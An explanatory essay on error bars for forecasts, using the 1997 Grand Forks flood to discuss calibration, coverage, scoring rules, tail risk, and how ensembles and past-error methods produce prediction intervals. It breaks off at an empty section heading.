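# Error bars on predictions and whether planners should trust them

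## What is an error bar on a prediction, and why does a planner need one?

An error bar on a prediction is a range around the forecast value, stated with the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. With an error bar, the forecast "The river will crest at 49 feet" might become "The river will crest between 45 and 53 feet, with a probability of 95%." Statisticians call this range a prediction interval. Weather services, central banks, engineers and computer programs issue forecasts both with and without error bars. The forecaster is the person, institution, physical model or trained network that issues the prediction. The planner receives the prediction and chooses an action, and might be a mayor, a company or a piece of software.

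### The 1997 flood at Grand Forks

The Red River of the North runs between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. In the winter of 1996–97, repeated blizzards left a huge snowpack in the river's basin. The US National Weather Service's outlook of 27 February 1997 predicted a spring crest at the two towns of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49.0 feet if a normal amount did. The river crested on 22 April at 54.35 feet. By then levees had failed on both banks. MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007) reports that 50,000 people had to leave their homes. Damage in and around the towns came to about $3.6 billion.

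*Service Assessment and Hydraulic Analysis* (1998) is the National Weather Service's investigation of what happened to its own forecast. An agency's account of its own work calls for some caution, but this one is detailed and often critical of the agency. The chapter *Service Delivery* reports that in twelve outlooks for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1997, the river reached or passed the higher of the two published values six times. So 49 feet was roughly a median, with about an even chance that the water would go higher.

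Hardly anyone seems to have read it that way. Many users took the two values, 47.5 and 49 feet, for a minimum and a maximum. When crest forecasts replaced the outlook in mid-April, some people took those for a maximum too, and others took them as certain. Those who allowed for some error put it anywhere from 2% to 10% of the crest, or one to five feet on a forecast of 50 feet. The 49-foot value was also only 0.2 foot above the record from 1979, a flood the city had survived, and many residents concluded that they were ready.

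Repetition made the 49-foot forecast seem even more certain. According to the National Weather Service's timetable of the flood, the river model indicated on 3 April that the crest might be well below 49 feet, but the forecasters were reluctant to lower the figure. Two days later a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation, more than the "normal" amount the figure assumed. The forecasters dropped the condition of normal precipitation but kept repeating 49 feet until 13 April, so readers could not tell that the same number now rested on quite different information. From 14 April the forecast rose in steps from 50 feet to 54, and the people fighting the flood kept preparing to add "just one more foot". The forecasters issued the 54-foot forecast on the evening of 18 April, the day levees failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet.

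Besides the misreading, there was a physical error. Flood models calculate flow, the volume of water passing per second, but a town needs to know the stage, the height of the water at its gauge. A rating curve converts one into the other. The US Geological Survey draws these curves from measured flows and does not normally extend them past the highest flow on record. For higher flows, the Weather Service's software extrapolated the curve, and near the old record at East Grand Forks the result was inaccurate. The chapter *Forecasting Methodology* puts the gap between the stage calculated from the simulated flow and the true stage at about 3.8 feet. Of this, 2.0 feet came from the river's very gentle slope, which makes the same flow stand at different heights as a flood rises and falls. Bridges accounted for 0.8 foot and a missed peak in the flow for 0.4. The analysts could not explain the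 other 0.6.

The relation between flow and stage had never been consistent. During that April alone, stages at a flow of 30,000 cubic feet per second varied by as much as 6 feet, largely because of ice downstream. The data for an error bar therefore existed, and the survey team recommended that future forecasts include the range of stages recorded at the predicted flow.

The Weather Service's *Executive Summary* blames the miss on an "unprecedented complex interaction" of conditions. In *Completing the Forecast* (2006), the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, drew on Pielke's *Who decides?* (1999) and wrote that the flood was well within the typical error of the river forecasts. It added that nobody had told the public or even other federal agencies about that error. Both accounts can be true, because an unprecedented cause can produce an error of ordinary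 size. Someone deciding how high to stack sandbags mainly needs to know how large the error could be.

### Distributions, widths and kinds of uncertainty

A predictive distribution is a forecast that gives a probability to every possible outcome. The National Weather Service now publishes an outline of one for the river at Grand Forks several times before each spring melt. Its *Spring Flood and Water Resources Outlook* (2026), issued on 26 February, gave the river a 95% chance of rising above 26.9 feet at some point from March to May, a 50% chance of rising above 37.1 feet and a 5% chance of rising above 47.3 feet. A planner can take error bars of several widths from the outlook's table. The 90% interval runs from 26.9 to 47.3 feet and the 50% interval from 31.3 to 41.9 feet.

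Those intervals are wide. Statisticians use "sharpness" to mean how narrow or concentrated a forecast is, and it usually improves as the event approaches. On 20 April 1997, with the river already at 53.7 feet, the Weather Service forecast a crest of 54.0 feet with fluctuations of 0.1 to 0.3 foot. Anyone can issue a narrow interval, so it is useful only if the forecaster is also calibrated, meaning that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) turned this into a rule that forecasters should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

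The width of an honest error bar has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty from what the forecaster does not know. Seen from February 1997, the April blizzard was chance. The bad rating curve was ignorance, and of a kind that study could have reduced: the Army Corps of Engineers already had a hydraulically extended curve for Grand Forks, which it had drawn up for a project it never built. (The border is less clean than the names suggest. With perfect knowledge of the atmosphere, the blizzard might have counted as ignorance too.)

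A planner choosing a levee height needs an error bar wide enough to cover both chance and ignorance, but a method can account only for chance. To make the 2026 table, the Weather Service started its model from the current snow, soil and river conditions, ran it with the weather of each of 70 past years, and ranked the resulting crests. That samples the weather well. But as the outlook describes the procedure, only precipitation and temperature vary between runs, so a faulty rating curve would shift every crest in the table together, and the spread would not reflect the error.

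### The principle that forecasts should be distributions

Meteorologists started out issuing probabilities, stopped, and spent much of the twentieth century reintroducing them. The National Research Council recounts this history. Cleveland Abbe, who organised the first American forecasting group, titled his first official bulletin in 1871 "Synopsis and Probabilities" and earned the nickname "Old Probabilities". By 1889 the official word was "forecasts". In 1906 the Australian meteorologist W. E. Cooke wanted forecasters to attach a number to their confidence, and in 1920 C. Hallenbeck of the US Weather Bureau proposed giving the chance of rain as a percentage. Most forecasters, however, moved away from probabilities. They expected better physics to remove the uncertainty, and the first computer forecasts, around 1950, encouraged that expectation.

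Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s undercut that hope. He showed that in a chaotic atmosphere small errors in the starting conditions grow into large errors in the forecast, so better models and instruments can extend how far ahead forecasts are useful, but not indefinitely. American forecasters began to issue chances of rain in 1965. In 1974 C. E. Leith proposed running a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points and using their spread to measure uncertainty. Computers were too slow for this to become routine until the early 1990s.

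Tennekes, Baede and Opsteegh presented *Forecasting forecast skill* at a European workshop in 1986, and Roulston (2005) credits them with the maxim "No forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill". In 2006, the National Research Council similarly said that no forecast is complete without a description of its uncertainty. Hydrologists were slower to adopt this principle. *The Case for Probabilistic Forecasting in Hydrology* (2001), published four years after the Grand Forks flood, still describes most operational river forecasting as a search for the single best estimate.

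Statisticians reached the same conclusion more directly. Gneiting and colleagues argue that forecasts should be probability distributions over future events, because forecasts reduce uncertainty but generally do not remove it. They credit the idea to Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). They also repeat a result that explains why the whole distribution is better than any summary of it. If a forecaster issues exactly the distribution from which the outcome is drawn, every user will prefer that forecaster to all others, whatever the user stands to lose from different kinds of error. No single number has this property, because the number a user needs depends on those losses.

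### How a planner uses the width

To see the dependence, suppose a town has a 49-foot levee. The forecast for the river's crest is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 49 feet and a standard deviation of 2 feet, so the crest has about a 95% chance of falling between 45 and 53 feet. Each extra foot of levee costs 1 unit, say a million dollars, and if the river overtops the levee, the damage is 100 units.

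Decision theorists give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the planner given the action taken. Here utility is simply cost with a minus sign. The planner's best response is the action with the highest expected utility if the forecast is taken as true, which in this case means the levee height with the lowest expected cost. Write h for the height, c for the cost of a foot, L for the loss from overtopping and F(h) for the probability that the crest stays at or below h. The expected cost is then

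c·h + L·(1 − F(h)).

Raising the levee slightly costs c per foot. It also saves the loss L in those cases where the crest would have fallen within the added height, and the probability of that, per foot, is the density f(h), the height of the bell curve at h. Above 49 feet the density falls as the levee rises, so the planner should keep building until the saving has shrunk to the cost:

L·f(h) = c.

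For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the solution is

h = m + s·√(2·ln(L / (c·s·√(2π)))).

With these figures the town builds to about 53.9 feet and accepts a 0.7% risk of overtopping. With a standard deviation of 1 foot, it would build to about 51.7 feet. The central forecast is 49 feet in both cases, so the 2.2-foot difference in levee height comes entirely from the width of the error bar.

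Planners with the same forecast, 49 feet with a standard deviation of 2 feet, should build to different heights if they have different amounts to lose. The owner of a warehouse who would lose 20 units should build to about 52.3 feet, and a hospital that would lose 1,000 should build to about 55.5. A forecaster would need to know their finances to give each of them a single number, and one who gives them all 49 feet has, in effect, made the decision for them. The meteorologist Glenn Brier objected to forecasts for this reason as early as 1944, according to the National Research Council.

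The Council also reports Allan Murphy's 1977 proof about a simpler choice, where the planner only decides whether to pay for protection. Reliable probabilities were always worth more than yes-or-no forecasts or long-run averages. Even unreliable probabilities were worth more than yes-or-no forecasts for most ratios of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents.

### The case for a single number

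People may want a single number because their decision requires one. A levee has one height, and a city engineer has to order it quickly when the river is rising by the hour. Some of the users whom the National Weather Service team interviewed asked for a single best estimate. Others would accept a range only if it was narrow, about two feet from top to bottom, and some said they would look only at the highest value in it. Some users wanted a full probability distribution, but the team found no common theme and did not recommend an immediate move to ranges or probabilities. The National Research Council observes that people had grown comfortable with single values and used their own experience to decide how far to trust them.

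At Grand Forks that experience was the problem. Readers who were given no error bar guessed its width, and most guessed too narrow. The users who would look only at the top of a range had a better case than it may seem, since the invented town also builds for a crest far above the median. But "the highest value" means nothing without a probability attached. In the example, the top of a 90% interval is 52.3 feet, well below the 53.9 feet the town should build for, given its costs.

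In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff explains why experts are reluctant to state probabilities. They worry that the numbers will look more precise than the evidence allows, that lay people will misunderstand them, and that critics will hold them against the forecaster. Fischhoff replies that verbal hedges do worse. When the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by calling an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1. According to Fischhoff, behavioural research shows that most people like explicit numbers and can get the main message from them. People who are confused by a "70% chance of rain" usually understand the figure fairly well but are unsure whether it refers to part of the area, part of the day, or the chance of any rain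 at the gauge.

A headline number remains useful, and a forecaster can always get one from the distribution but can't get the distribution from the number. By 2009 the Weather Service's outlook for Grand Forks reached the public as a 50% chance of 47.6 feet (Claims Journal, *North Dakota’s Grand Forks Declares Spring Flood Emergency*, 2009). Stating the probability removes the misreading of 1997. The spring outlook is a distribution, but the Weather Service's seven-day river forecasts still give one value for each time, and Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, found that the error in its daily forecasts could be several feet.

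In *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, Todhunter (2011) criticizes forecasters and officials in the 1997 response for "probability-thinking" and argues that they should have considered the worst case. Thethinking he describes is planning for the outcome that seemed most likely, which a single-number forecast encourages. A distribution keeps the bad cases in the calculation, weighted by the probability the forecaster gave them.

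### When the width is wrong

Relying on the error bar is dangerous if the error bar is wrong. Suppose the forecaster tells the invented town that the standard deviation is 1 foot when it is really 2. The town calculates correctly, builds to 51.7 feet and believes the risk of overtopping is about 0.3%, but the true risk is about 9%.

| Standard deviation the planner is told | True standard deviation | Levee height | Risk the planner believes | True risk | True expected cost (building above 49 feet, plus flood loss) |
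|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 feet | 2 feet | 53.9 feet | 0.7% | 0.7% | 5.6 |
| 1 foot | 2 feet | 51.7 feet | 0.3% | 9% | 11.4 |
| 1 foot | 1 foot | 51.7 feet | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| 2 feet | 1 foot | 53.9 feet | 0.7% | almost nil | 4.9 |

An error bar half as wide as it should be costs the town 5.8 units more than the right one would, while one twice as wide as it should be costs only 1.9 more. Even the narrow error bar is far better than none, since a town that took 49 feet as certain would add nothing to its levee and face an expected loss of 50. But the town with the narrow error bar has no reason to feel uneasy, because it expects a total cost of about 3 and its arithmetic is correct.

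The wider error bar would not have protected the town in 1997 either, because the real crest of 54.35 feet would have gone over a levee of 53.9 feet. With a standard deviation of 2 feet, a crest that high has a probability of about 0.4%. The town may have been very unlucky, or 2 feet may also have been too narrow, and one flood is not enough to tell which. The planner's calculation is only as good as the width of the error bar, and it does not test that width, so the planner also needs to know when it is safe to act as if the error bars were right.

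## What makes error bars accurate, and how can that be checked?

It takes many forecasts to tell bad luck from an error bar of the wrong width. The usual way to check is to sort forecasts into groups and, in each group, compare the stated probability with how often the event happened. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the groups.

### Calibration, coverage and whole distributions

The simplest forecast to check is a probability for a yes-or-no event, such as the river passing flood stage this week. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Formally, a forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

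E[Y | forecast = p] = p.

The definition relies on groups, such as all the weeks given a 30% chance, because nobody observes the true probability for a single week, only whether the water came up. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, add that two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same day, one giving rain a 60% chance and the other 30%. Both can be calibrated because each figure matches how often it rains across a different group of days.

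The equivalent for an interval is coverage, the share of cases in which the outcome falls inside it. 90% error bars should have 90% coverage. If the town's forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 foot when the true one is 2 feet, its 90% error bars cover only 59% of crests.

To check a whole forecast distribution, statisticians use the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. It is written F(x), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and x is the outcome. Under a forecast of 49 feet with a standard deviation of 2, a crest of 49 feet has a PIT of 0.5, and the actual crest of 54.35 feet has a PIT of 0.996. If the forecasts are right, the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth in each tenth of the range. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U-shaped histogram of PITs often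 means that the error bars are too narrow, a hump means that they are too wide, and a slope means that the forecasts are biased. The forecaster with half the true standard deviation would produce a U, with 26% of PITs in the lowest tenth of the range and 26% in the highest.

Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts, so it may seem irrelevant to a town that builds one levee. *The calibration question* (1984) objects that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any single event. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, offers a reply that doesn't depend on a long run. Höltgen defines calibration on a finite set of forecasts and requires only that the stated probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. A planner who cares equally about each event in the set can then calculate the total gain or loss in advance,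 without knowing which events will happen. Because the reply concerns totals, it is less useful to a town with a single levee than to an insurer of a thousand towns.

### Measuring the error

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose a forecaster gives a flood a 20% chance in 500 cases and an 80% chance in another 500, and floods follow in 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. The first point lies above the diagonal and the second below it, which is the pattern of overconfidence.

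The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two axes:

ECE = E |E[Y | p] − p|.

In the example, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. Gopalan and Hu call the ECE arguably the most popular measure of miscalibration, but spend much of their survey on replacements for it. One fault is that a tiny change in the forecasts can change the ECE greatly. A forecaster who always states 50% for an event that happens half the time has an ECE of zero. If the forecaster instead stated 50.1% before every event and 49.9% before every non-event, the ECE would rise to almost 0.5, even though the forecasts would be, if anything, more informative.

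The ECE is also unreliable on finite records. If no two stated probabilities are identical, each group contains one forecast, so its observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts spread evenly between one third and two thirds to show that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can look badly miscalibrated on a record of any length. The standard remedy is to round the forecasts into bins. Coarse bins group different forecasts together, while fine bins hold too few cases. The best compromise for n forecasts uses about ∛n bins, and the remaining error shrinks only as 1/∛n. A thousand forecasts therefore support about ten bins, and halving the error takes eight times as many forecasts. An ECE published without its bins and sample size is hard to interpret.

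A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises on average by stating what it believes. The best known is the Brier score, the average of (Y − p)², where lower is better. A forecaster who believes that the chance is q but states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and only p = q makes this as small as possible.

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms:

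Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the observed frequency in each group and the overall frequency, and it measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall frequency, and the forecaster cannot affect it.

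Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the terms of the decomposition are differences between the scores of three forecasters. The first is the original forecaster. The second is a recalibrated copy, which replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was stated. The third always states the event's overall frequency.

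| Forecaster | States | Observed frequency | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% or 80% | 30% or 70% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Recalibrated copy | 30% or 70% | 30% or 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Long-run average | always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Recalibrating the original forecast improves its score by 0.01, which is its reliability term. The recalibrated forecast scores 0.04 better than always predicting the long-run average, and that difference is the resolution. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended this decomposition to all proper scores.

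### Calibration without knowledge

The forecaster in the table's last row is perfectly calibrated, but a planner learns nothing from it about the week ahead. The overconfident forecaster has the better score despite being miscalibrated, because it can tell dangerous weeks from safe ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot add resolution. A planner should therefore choose the overconfident forecaster and correct its figures, provided the record is long enough to show what the correction should be. On a short record, chance differences between groups look like resolution, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that splitting the score into reliability and resolution then overstates what recalibration could achieve.

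For whole distributions, the counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{x ≤ y})² dy,

where 1{x ≤ y} is 1 if the outcome x is at or below y and 0 otherwise. At each river level y, the formula computes the Brier penalty for the forecast that the crest will stay at or below y, and the integral adds the penalties up. The result comes out in feet, and for a single-number forecast it is simply the absolute error. With the real crest of 54.35 feet, a bare forecast of 49 feet has a CRPS of 5.35. A bell curve around 49 feet has a CRPS of about 4.8 if its standard deviation is 1 foot and 4.2 if it is 2 feet.

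Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how much a calibration check can miss. For each of 10,000 simulated days, they drew a state of the atmosphere from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a bell curve of variance 1 centered on that state. The ideal forecaster knew the state, while the climatological forecaster ignored it and issued the long-run distribution of outcomes every day. Both had flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, respectively. But the climatological forecaster's intervals averaged 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, and its CRPS, where lower is better, was 0.78 compared with 0.56.

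Another forecaster in the simulation, an example borrowed from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigned each day's forecast at random to one of three students. The first student's forecasts were half a unit too high, the second's were half a unit too low and the third's were too wide. Every forecast was wrong, but the errors nearly cancelled, so the 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes.

### Average coverage and coverage case by case

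Errors in coverage can also cancel between easy days and hard ones. Suppose nine days in ten are calm and one is stormy, and a forecaster's 95% error bars cover 98% of outcomes on calm days and 68% on stormy ones. Average coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, as advertised, but almost one outcome in three falls outside the error bars on stormy days, when the levee matters.

The climatological forecaster has this fault too. Its 90% intervals cover 98% of outcomes when the state of the atmosphere is exactly average and 63% when the state is two standard deviations above average. It still satisfies distribution calibration, which *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Simple Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2021) describes as the strongest notion of calibration. Distribution calibration requires that the outcomes in all the cases that received the same predictive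 distribution follow that distribution. The forecaster meets this requirement by issuing the long-run distribution every day, regardless of current conditions.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference between average and case-by-case coverage with a doctor who gives each patient a 95% range for the effect of a drug. Average (marginal) coverage allows the doctor to be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the ranges for older patients are right often enough to keep the overall rate at 95%. Case-by-case (conditional) coverage requires each patient's range to have a 95% chance of containing the drug's effect, given that patient's age, history and symptoms.

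Some methods guarantee average coverage with hardly any assumptions, but no useful method can do the same for case-by-case coverage. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that if a method guarantees case-by-case coverage whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every point, except at exact values that recur with positive probability. This happens because, when the measurements are continuous, no past patient exactly matches the new one. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, we cannot use the data to rule out a quite different outcome at the new patient's exact combination of measurements.

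Barber and colleagues then relax the requirement to 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to meet it is to issue 99.5% error bars. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell in one group of 10%, that group's miss rate would be 5%. The paper's main theorem is that no assumption-free method can do essentially better. Protecting groups of 1% would require 99.95% error bars, which would be too wide for most planners to use.

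Planners do better if they name the groups in advance. A town can check the calm and stormy days separately, and a forecaster can widen the error bars on the stormy ones. Gopalan and Hu describe a general version, multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many subgroups. This approach protects only the groups that somebody named, and each group's error bars must be checked with data from that group. In the example above, ten years of daily forecasts contain only about 365 stormy days.

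### Calibration in the tails

A levee builder cares most about the far end of the distribution, which has little effect on ordinary scores. If the true standard deviation is 2 feet, a forecaster who states 2 feet gets an average CRPS of 1.13 feet, and one who states 1 foot gets 1.22. The second forecaster's score is only 8% worse, but relying on that forecaster roughly doubles the town's expected cost, from 5.6 units to 11.4.

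*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail, and extends it to sets of scores used together. A forecast can be badly wrong about the tail with hardly any effect on its average score, because the cases affected are so rare. A forecaster can also pass the ordinary calibration check, a flat PIT histogram, and still give unreliable forecasts of extremes.

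Their alternative, tail calibration, sets two conditions on outcomes above a high threshold t. The first concerns occurrence:

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1,

which means that outcomes pass the threshold as often as the forecasts gave them a chance to, on average. The second concerns severity. Among the outcomes that do pass t, the PITs computed from the part of the forecast above t must spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both conditions must hold in the limit as t rises towards the highest possible outcome.

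Neither condition is enough alone. A forecaster can describe correctly how far floods rise above 54 feet and still be wrong by any factor about how often they reach 54. Allen and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which the forecast chances of passing the threshold are right on average but the forecaster cannot tell which days are dangerous. Extreme outcomes then arrive mostly on days with mild forecasts, and they exceed the threshold by far more than those forecasts allowed. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) acknowledges that the definition concerns an infinitely distant threshold, while a check has to use a finite one. In practice, that threshold must be low enough that some outcomes have passed it.

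### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a forecaster has issued n independent error bars and none has missed. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%, so

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact formula for small medical trials. The approximation is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against reading "no events" as "no risk" and recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked.

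By this rule, it takes about 3,000 cases without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 cases if there is one miss. Grand Forks has one spring crest a year, so it provides only one case a year. The Weather Service reviewed 12 spring outlooks after the 1997 flood, and even if none had missed, they would not have ruled out a miss rate of 22%.

Checking the middle of a distribution takes much less data than checking its tails. In twenty forecasts, accurate 90% error bars should miss about twice, while the error bars of the forecaster who used half the true standard deviation should miss about eight times. A couple of decades of forecasts would therefore raise serious doubt about that forecaster, if someone kept count. Checking the risk of overtopping by watching the levee takes longer. The town that believed this risk was 0.3%, when it was really 9%, has a 39%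 chance of ten dry springs in a row. It would take 32 dry springs to make 9% implausible, and about 1,000 to support 0.3%.

These numbers assume that cases are independent, which forecasts rarely are. A weather service might collect 3,000 crest forecasts from 100 gauges over 30 springs. If the error bars for all the gauges hold or fail together each spring, the record contains only 30 independent cases, and even if it shows no misses, the true miss rate could be almost 10%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between gauges in the same spring reduces the 3,000 forecasts to the equivalent of about 275 independent ones, by the usual correction from survey statistics. Gauges can be correlated because they share weather, or because the forecaster uses the same method for all of them. A faulty method of extending rating curves, for example, would make the forecasts for many gauges wrong in the same flood.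 The statistician J. M. Harrison made this point about human judgement in 1977, noting that a person's estimates of the height of the Eiffel Tower and the population of the USSR are related because the same person made them.

Rare disasters combine all these difficulties. Checking forecasts of them requires the longest records, and they tend to strike many places at once, so a hundred flooded gauges may count as only one observation. By the time there were 3,000 springs of records from one river, its channel, its climate and the forecasting model would all have changed. A stated risk of 1 in 1,000 therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail. A track record can hardly ever confirm such a figure, although two disasters in ten years would be enough to discredit it.

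### What the forecaster's own confidence is worth

When the record is too short, a planner may want to rely on the forecaster's own confidence instead. A theorem that Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) seems to support this. It concerns a coherent Bayesian, a forecaster who starts with a probability distribution over everything that might be observed, updates it by the rules of probability, and never considers a set of bets fair if it is certain to lose. Each day the forecaster states a probability for the next day's event and then learns the outcome.

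Suppose someone selects a test set of days by any rule that doesn't use a day's outcome to decide whether to include it, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%". According to the theorem, the forecaster must be certain that, if the set grows without end, the gap between the share of days on which the event happens and the average stated probability will shrink to zero. This is because the forecaster's expected value for each day's error, Y − p, is zero given everything known beforehand. The errors therefore have no systematic direction, and their average over the selected days shrinks to zero.

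Dawid considered the result "destructive" for the theory of coherence. He could not accept a theory that gives zero probability to something as ordinary as being miscalibrated. Suppose that for years 80% of maximum temperatures have come out above the forecaster's stated medians. Anyone else would conclude that the medians are too low. But under the forecaster's own distribution, each temperature had an independent 50% chance of exceeding its median, so a coherent forecaster has to attribute the whole run to chance and cannot adjust the next median because of it.

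Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, accepted the theorem and found its conclusion reasonable as a belief about what one will have learned in the infinitely distant future. He also stressed that being coherent requires very little. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent and certain of being calibrated, even though their forecasts will fail within a week.

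Later critics showed that no forecaster's certainty could be justified in every possible world. For any forecaster, Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, constructed a weather process whose true chance of rain always differs from the forecast. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proved that every forecasting system fails on "typical" sequences of outcomes, even by a very weak standard of calibration. "Typical" is used here in its topological sense, which does not mean probable. The proof relies on an imagined opponent who repeatedly makes it snow when the forecast chance is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Real weather does not behave this way, and Belot accepts that the result poses no special problem for practical statisticians.

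Every coherent forecaster that gets feedback is certain that its calibration is good, whether or not it is, so this certainty doesn't help a planner tell which forecasters are well calibrated. Dawid advised forecasters to treat their probabilities as tentatively as they would the output of an outside statistical system, and to modify or replace them when their record is poor. He conceded that doing so is incoherent and that the new forecasts are not guaranteed to be better calibrated than the old ones.

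## How are error bars produced, and what does each method assume?

Forecasters can use a record of past forecasts to produce error bars as well as to check them. They can also run many versions of a model, update a prior distribution, or train a network to output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Every method assumes something about how the next case relates to what the forecaster already has.

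### Past errors

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone" that shows where the centre of a storm will probably travel. Forecasters draw a circle around the storm's predicted position at intervals up to five days ahead, then join the circles. Each circle is just large enough to hold two-thirds of the Center's errors at that range over the previous five years. The Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026) gives Atlantic radii of 39 nautical miles at one day, 95 at three days and 200 at five, calculated from the errors of 2021 to 2025. The storm has about a one-in-three chance of missing any given circle, so its chance of staying inside all of them is less than two-thirds.

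The cone's radii are the same for every storm in a season. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026), errors are typically small in years when most storms follow the low-latitude trade winds, and can be larger when many forecasts involve the mid-latitude westerlies. Pooling five years of errors gives a stable average, but the resulting cone is probably too wide for the predictable storms and too narrow for the others.

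For 2026 the Center introduced an experimental cone made of ellipses. It separates errors in speed (how far the storm gets ahead of or behind the forecast) from errors in direction (how far it strays to the left or right), and uses the 90th percentile of each. The Center expects each ellipse to contain the storm 90% of the time, but whether it does depends on how the Center combines the two errors. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, and each axis reached only the 90th percentile of its own error, the ellipse would contain just 74% of storms. The axes would need to be about 30% longer to contain 90%.

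The new shape still does not depend on the storm being forecast. Both cones are right only if the coming season's storms are, on average, about as hard to forecast as those of the previous five years. If forecasts keep improving, the cones will be slightly too wide.

### Ensembles

Leith's set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, now called an ensemble, produces an error bar that varies from case to case. A weather service makes dozens of estimates of the current atmosphere, all consistent with the measurements, and runs its model from each. The more the results differ, the wider the error bar. The share of runs in which a river rises above 49 feet serves as the probability that it will.

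The Hurricane Center's storm surge model combines this method with the previous one. It starts from the official forecast, uses past errors to vary the storm's landfall, forward speed, intensity and size, and simulates the flooding for each variation. The published map shows the water level that the flooding has a 10% chance of exceeding at each place.

Machine learning researchers build ensembles from neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to fit examples. Training usually starts from random numbers, so training the same network several times produces slightly different networks, which together are called a deep ensemble. The networks tend to agree on inputs like the training examples and may disagree on others. Rudner and Toner (2024) warn in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that nobody can verify that the networks will disagree on any particular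 input.

The spread of an ensemble leaves out any error that its members have in common. The runs behind the Grand Forks outlook, for example, all share a rating curve. If half the variance of the forecast error comes from a shared flaw, the spread is 71% as wide as it should be, and error bars meant to cover 90% of outcomes cover about 76%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Chavare trained ten networks to imitate a physical simulation of a car's bumper beam hitting a barrier, then tested them on five simulations they had not seen. Error bars of two standard deviations, which should cover about 95%, covered the simulated movement of one point on the beam only 42% of the time. In two of the five tests, nine of the ten networks made almost the same wrong predictions, so the error bars missed at about 19 time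 steps in 20. Five tests at one point are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that networks can agree closely and still be wrong.

An ensemble's error bars are accurate only if its members differ in all the ways the forecast could be wrong, and by the right amounts.

### Bayesian inference and learned variances

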